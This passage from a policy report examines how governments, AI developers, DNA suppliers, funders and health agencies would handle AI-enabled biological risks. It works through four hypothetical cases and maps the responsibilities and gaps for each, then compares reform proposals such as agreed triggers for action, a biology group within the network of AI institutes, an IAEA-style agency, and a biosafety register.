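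The guidance doesn't yet cover the work that matters most for AI. It refers funders to their own rules or other existing guidelines for research done entirely on a computer, such as training a biological AI tool. It also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to a physical product, such as an engineered organism. NTI says a separate framework for this second kind of work is forthcoming. Until it appears, funders that follow the Compact's guidance must write their own questions for a project in which AI designs a dangerous virus, although the guidance gives them detailed questions for conventional experiments with one.

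## Who would act in a concrete case, and where is nobody responsible?

Four invented cases, set under the rules of December 2026, help show where the institutions' work connects. In each, somebody could stop or limit the danger. The most common gap is that nobody is required to pass on a warning, so the people who could help may never hear of the problem.

### A model that gives beginners serious help

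An American AI company tests a new general-purpose model before release, and the results suggest that it gives novices serious help with dangerous biology. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and plans to sell the model in Europe.

The company would almost certainly know first, because it runs most of the tests. AISI and CAISI would find out independently only if the company gave them access. An outside expert could also check the company's reasoning. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio did this for the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and calls its review the first of its kind. Such a review would help in this case only if it came before the release.

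The company must send the AI Office its assessment by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. It has no similar duty to the British government or US federal agencies. Under California's law, a worrying test result would probably not count as an incident, but the company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. If it sold the model only outside Europe, it might not have to tell any government beforehand.

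The company can withhold the model anywhere in the world, while the AI Office can only keep it off the EU market. The company would most likely release the model with stronger safeguards and reserve the riskiest abilities for approved users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users for advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, as The Irish Times reported in September 2026.

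A model that makes beginners more capable also matters to DNA suppliers, laboratories and health agencies, but nobody has to warn them. AI developers can share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include no DNA companies. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearinghouse through which AI developers, American agencies and other companies would share early information about dangerous capabilities. No similar clearinghouse appears to exist for biology.

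### A biological tool from a university

A university research group trains a powerful biological AI tool and puts its weights online. The university is in a non-EU country that has no AI institute.

Probably nobody would check the tool before release. Colleagues or a journal's reviewers might raise concerns, and researchers who survey new tools might notice it after people had started to download it.

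The group would have no legal duty to tell anyone, though its funder might require it to. In July 2026 the US government replaced its earlier rules on dangerous research with a single policy. Researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must now identify and manage the riskiest projects before the government awards any money. According to Chan and colleagues, the policy also prohibits federal support for certain international research. A foreign university with an American grant might therefore face questions, but it is unclear whether the policy covers training an AI tool.

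The university, the funder or the journal could persuade the group to delay releasing the model's weights. After release, the website that hosts the weights could remove them, but it could not remove copies that people had already made. Export controls would probably not help, because they usually exempt published research.

Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI and biosecurity, worries more about open tools from universities than about those from drug companies, which mostly keep their tools and data private. In an interview with Owens (2026) for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, she suggested giving only legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive data. One proposal would sort biological datasets into levels, with stricter controls on those that are easier to misuse. A Lawfare podcast points out that this could give the United States some influence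 over a tool built abroad, since most of the sensitive data comes from the United States. The controls would not affect data that is already public.

Once the tool was out, the remaining protection would be DNA suppliers and health agencies, which might not know that it existed.

### A worrying DNA order

A customer orders DNA that matches part of a dangerous pathogen. The supplier is in a country without screening rules, and the customer receives no US federal funding.

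The supplier would notice only if it had chosen to screen its orders, perhaps as a member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium or with IBBIS's free software. It could then ask the customer for an explanation, refuse the order or call the police, but it would have no duty to report the order. Under Resolution 1540, the supplier's government should have laws against helping terrorists to obtain biological weapons, but those laws might not mention DNA orders.

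If the customer lived abroad, a warning would also have to reach the police there. Under the new American policy, the FBI will receive some flagged orders, but only from screening systems that take part. Chan and colleagues recommend that suppliers share information to recognise repeated suspicious activity that a single company might miss.

The supplier would probably not know whether AI had played a part. Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, wants tools that can trace an AI-generated sequence to its source. Researchers have proposed methods for marking such sequences but so far have tested them only on computers, and it is unclear how often the methods would raise false alarms.

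### An outbreak that may be deliberate

Hospitals in one country report an unusual disease, and investigators suspect that somebody released it and used AI to prepare the attack. The country is a member of WHO and a party to the BWC.

Doctors, laboratories and health agencies would probably notice the outbreak first. Automatic sensors might help, but BioWatch, a US federal programme to detect biological attacks on cities, often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), these alarms reduced trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

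The government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that the outbreak may be an international emergency. Health agencies can then treat patients and contain the disease without knowing its origin. This response is the best-organised part of any of the four cases, but it depends on the country having laboratories, staff and medicines.

National police are responsible for finding the attacker, which can take years. The FBI took almost seven years to name its main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. If a government suspects another state, it can complain to the Security Council under the BWC. It can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, under a mechanism that dates from the 1980s. The Secretary-General can call on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, but has no permanent team of inspectors and needs the host country's permission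 to send people there.

No institution has the specific job of establishing whether AI was involved. The best evidence might be in a developer's account records, which police could request. But if the attacker had run an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer would have no records of its use. A developer that knew or reasonably suspected that its model had contributed to a death would have to inform the AI Office if the EU's rules covered the model.

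Investigators may not learn much from the pathogen itself either. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, warns in a paper listed in Homeland Security Newswire that AI could design agents that escape existing methods of tracing an attack to its source, though it also thinks AI could improve those methods. In July 2026 the commission called for American investment in this work, along with better surveillance and testing of models (Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*). The company Radical Numerics says its model can already recognise AI-engineered pathogens, but a government would need independent evidence of the model's accuracy before accusing anyone.

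### Where the table is empty

In the table, **nobody** marks an empty cell or part of one, where no institution has the duty or power in question.

| Case | Who would notice | Who must hear of it | Who could stop it | Who would respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives novices serious help | The developer; AISI or CAISI, if they have access | The AI Office, by the time of sale in the EU; elsewhere, **nobody** before release | The developer; the AI Office, within the EU | The developer, with new safeguards; **nobody** has to warn DNA suppliers or health agencies |
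| A university publishes an open-weight tool | **Nobody** has to check; colleagues or reviewers might | **Nobody**, unless the funder requires it | The university, funder or journal before release; **nobody** afterwards | **Nobody** in particular |
| A DNA order reaches a supplier without screening rules | The supplier, if it chooses to screen | **Nobody** | The supplier; the police, if they learn of it | The police, if they learn of it |
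| An outbreak may be deliberate and AI-assisted | Doctors, laboratories and health agencies | WHO, within 24 hours | Health agencies can contain the disease, and police can look for the attacker | Health agencies, WHO and the police; **nobody** has to establish AI's role |

The row for the university's tool has the most gaps. Moving the university to the EU would not change much, because the AI Act probably wouldn't cover the tool. Location matters more for the DNA order. If the supplier were American and its customer had a federal grant, most of that row would be filled once the new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

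In the first three cases, the people best able to stop the danger would also bear much of the burden of doing so. The developer would lose sales, the researchers would have to delay a publication, and the supplier would lose an order. Many would probably act responsibly anyway, but a system that relies on them to do so will work least well with people who are careless or short of money.

### How two published plans divide the work

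A table in Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review proposes responsibilities for eight groups: model developers, cloud providers, DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop synthesizers, laboratories, funders, regulators and public-health agencies. For each group, it gives a main obligation, the point the group controls, and the current gap. DNA suppliers, for instance, should check customers and sequences before filling an order, and funders should make their support depend on a biosecurity review.

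Several of the gaps the review identifies match the four cases. Developers have no standard thresholds for dangerous capabilities, funders enforce their conditions unevenly, and public-health agencies lack resources. The review also says that regulators have no binding way to verify screening or access to models. The November US policy has since introduced verified screening for federally funded buyers, although NIST still has to make it work.

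Most obligations in the review are recommendations, not existing legal duties. The review also lists each group's work separately, with little detail on who should warn whom. Police and AI institutes have no row of their own, although police would matter in the third and fourth cases. The list covers prevention better than investigation.

RAND's plan, published in August 2026, focuses on attacks that could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. Its nine measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse, and deter attacks. Guerra explained on RAND's podcast that an attacker might get past any single measure, so the measures should support one another.

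The right mix of measures depends on the attacker. Limits on information and materials might stop a person with few resources, but a state could get around them, so RAND would rely more on deterrence against states. It counts public-health preparedness as part of that deterrence, because an attack is less attractive if the target can quickly detect the disease and treat people.

RAND also addresses the missing duty to pass on warnings. Someone preparing an attack might use several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company could see something slightly odd without enough reason to act. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's summary, says that these signals form a pattern only when someone combines them, which requires a central system that no organisation can provide alone.

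A calculation with invented numbers supports the argument. Suppose three companies serve the same million customers, ten of whom are planning an attack. Each company's checks flag half of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. On average, one company alone would flag five attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the companies pooled their results and looked only at customers whom at least two had flagged, they would still find five attackers, but only about 300 innocent people.

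This assumes that the three checks raise false alarms independently, which is too optimistic. A vaccine researcher might set off all of them by asking about a virus, ordering its DNA and buying equipment to study it. The real list would therefore include many more innocent people, including many scientists whose work helps prevent outbreaks.

The hardest decision is who should run the system. The FBI is already due to receive some flagged DNA orders, so it could also take warnings from AI companies, but foreign companies might refuse to send customers' details to American police. Privacy and competition law could also be obstacles. Software may solve part of this problem, since SecureDNA compares an order with a secret list of dangerous sequences without revealing either. Somebody would still have to investigate the matches, and a false suspicion could damage a scientist's career.

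### Is it a problem that so many bodies are involved?

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 people from government, universities and industry. They described responsibilities as fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and companies, and some thought this had held back efforts to reduce biological risk. The federation suggests better coordination within the US government and clearer expectations for industry, which would be a much smaller change than creating a new agency.

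The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes a system centred on the United Nations. It argues that AI in general needs such a system because models and data cross borders, so one country's rules can't control them, and because governments with different priorities find it difficult to cooperate.

The opposing view is that a single body would be slow to create and hard to correct. In a 2020 paper on whether to centralise AI governance, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp accepted that a central institution could be more efficient and have more political weight, but warned that it might be slow and brittle, and that strict rules might discourage countries from joining. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

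Overlap can also catch mistakes. In the Network's first joint test, the institutes found faults in their methods only because they compared scores. One institute working alone might have published a wrong score. Separate bodies offer some protection when a government withdraws. WHO lost its largest contributor when the United States left, and a single AI agency could lose its largest contributor in the same way.

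These arguments are good where bodies overlap, as they do for the leading general-purpose models. A developer, an outside evaluator, two AI institutes and the AI Office might all examine the same system, and one could catch what another missed. But no institution would examine the university's tool. It would make sense to keep several testers for general-purpose models, and to give somebody clear responsibility for biological tools and for passing on warnings.

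How much reform is justified depends partly on how likely an attack is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Few people who could carry one out seem to want to. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety is more worried. He told The Irish Times that a serious incident, possibly even a real biological weapon, could come within a year. The past record is reassuring, but AI could change it by helping people who want to carry out an attack but have lacked the ability. Given this uncertainty, cheap measures that also help with natural outbreaks or accidents are easier to justify than a large new organisation.

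### A biology track in the Network

The Network of AI institutes could set up a permanent group on biology. No government appears to have proposed one in detail. The closest thing may be a workshop that RAND and NTI held in Paris in February 2025, where about 25 experts discussed the role AI institutes could play in biosecurity. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2025) summarises the discussion.

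The group would need its members' agreement, some money and a secure way to exchange material, but no new legal power. It could compare tests, agree on how to report results and warn members about a dangerous open-weight model, though it could not make a developer cooperate.

Secrecy is the most serious obstacle, both for governments and for the companies that lend them unreleased models. The group could avoid most of this problem by starting with open-weight models and harmless laboratory questions. That would improve the tests but tell members little about the most dangerous capabilities, so the group would still have to decide later how to handle sensitive results.

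### Agreed triggers for government action

Panjabi argues that governments should decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which actions. He bases this on his experience in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team at the White House had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Data from nearby hospitals showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president.

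For AI and biology, he proposes three signs, each with a response. If people without advanced training solve expert-level laboratory problems with AI, that would lead to independent testing before release. If someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or sends it to an automated laboratory, there should be tools to trace it. If AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, governments should extend screening at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and benchtop machines. One session of the Paris workshop also covered risk thresholds and ways to reduce the risks, according to RAND.

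Governments would need the power to require tests and screening. The AI Office has part of this power, but the White House agreement with AI companies is voluntary. In October, Panjabi noted that a Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January.

The signs are much harder to measure than the spread of influenza. One participant at the federation's meeting observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Results can also be ambiguous, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, so officials could argue about whether a study met the threshold. They could reduce such disputes by agreeing beforehand on the type of study, the size of the effect and the acceptable uncertainty.

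Some of Panjabi's responses, such as building tracing tools or passing a screening law, can also take years, so governments should start them before any warning sign appears. Triggers would work better for quick decisions, such as delaying a release, briefing ministers or telling DNA suppliers what to look for.

### An international agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed a similar body for the most powerful AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea. Both meant AI in general, not only biology. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive urged the UN Security Council to back a narrower measure, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The BWC already forbids states to do this, so a new ban would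 add most if it included enforcement or applied directly to private groups.

An agency of this kind would need governments to let inspectors test AI models, examine records and visit data centres. It would also need a way to respond when a company or country refused. OpenAI's leaders suggested that such an agency should cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

Chan and colleagues consider digital and biological products far harder to account for than nuclear material, and say the main unsolved problem is how to verify compliance. Inspectors can weigh uranium, for example, but they can't count copies of a model in the same way. A threshold based on computing power would also miss most biological AI tools.

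An agency would also be slow to set up. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in 1953 and the IAEA began work in 1957, but its wider inspections followed only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The BWC's members have struggled to agree even on a panel of scientific advisers. An agency might still be worthwhile in the long run for a few very large AI projects. It would not solve the cases of the university or the DNA supplier, and governments shouldn't put off simpler measures while they negotiate.

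### More attention to accidents

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that policy has focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI may lead more people to attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and laboratories with little money or safety training, and they may cause accidents. Accidents are more common than attacks, though usually less severe.

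GovAI has four priorities. Users would need a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before using AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. A central register would record incidents and near misses involving AI and biology. Insurers, funders and investors would take safety standards into account. Automated laboratories would have rules for containment and for when to stop an experiment for human review.

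Much of this could start without a new law. Developers can already require certificates from users, and funders can write safety standards into grants. A compulsory register would need legal authority, and it would have to protect people who report their own mistakes, since many would otherwise not report them.

The main weakness is that a determined attacker won't follow safety rules, and a state programme could even have excellent biosafety. Small laboratories might also struggle to pay for certificates, and some of the people GovAI is most concerned about work outside the usual rules. GovAI accepts that biosafety can't replace measures against deliberate attacks, although some precautions help with both, such as tracking dangerous materials and training the staff who handle them.

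The register could be especially useful because laboratories and AI developers could use it to report a problem before anyone is hurt. If its staff also had to pass serious warnings to DNA suppliers and health agencies, it would begin to fill the largest gap in the four cases.
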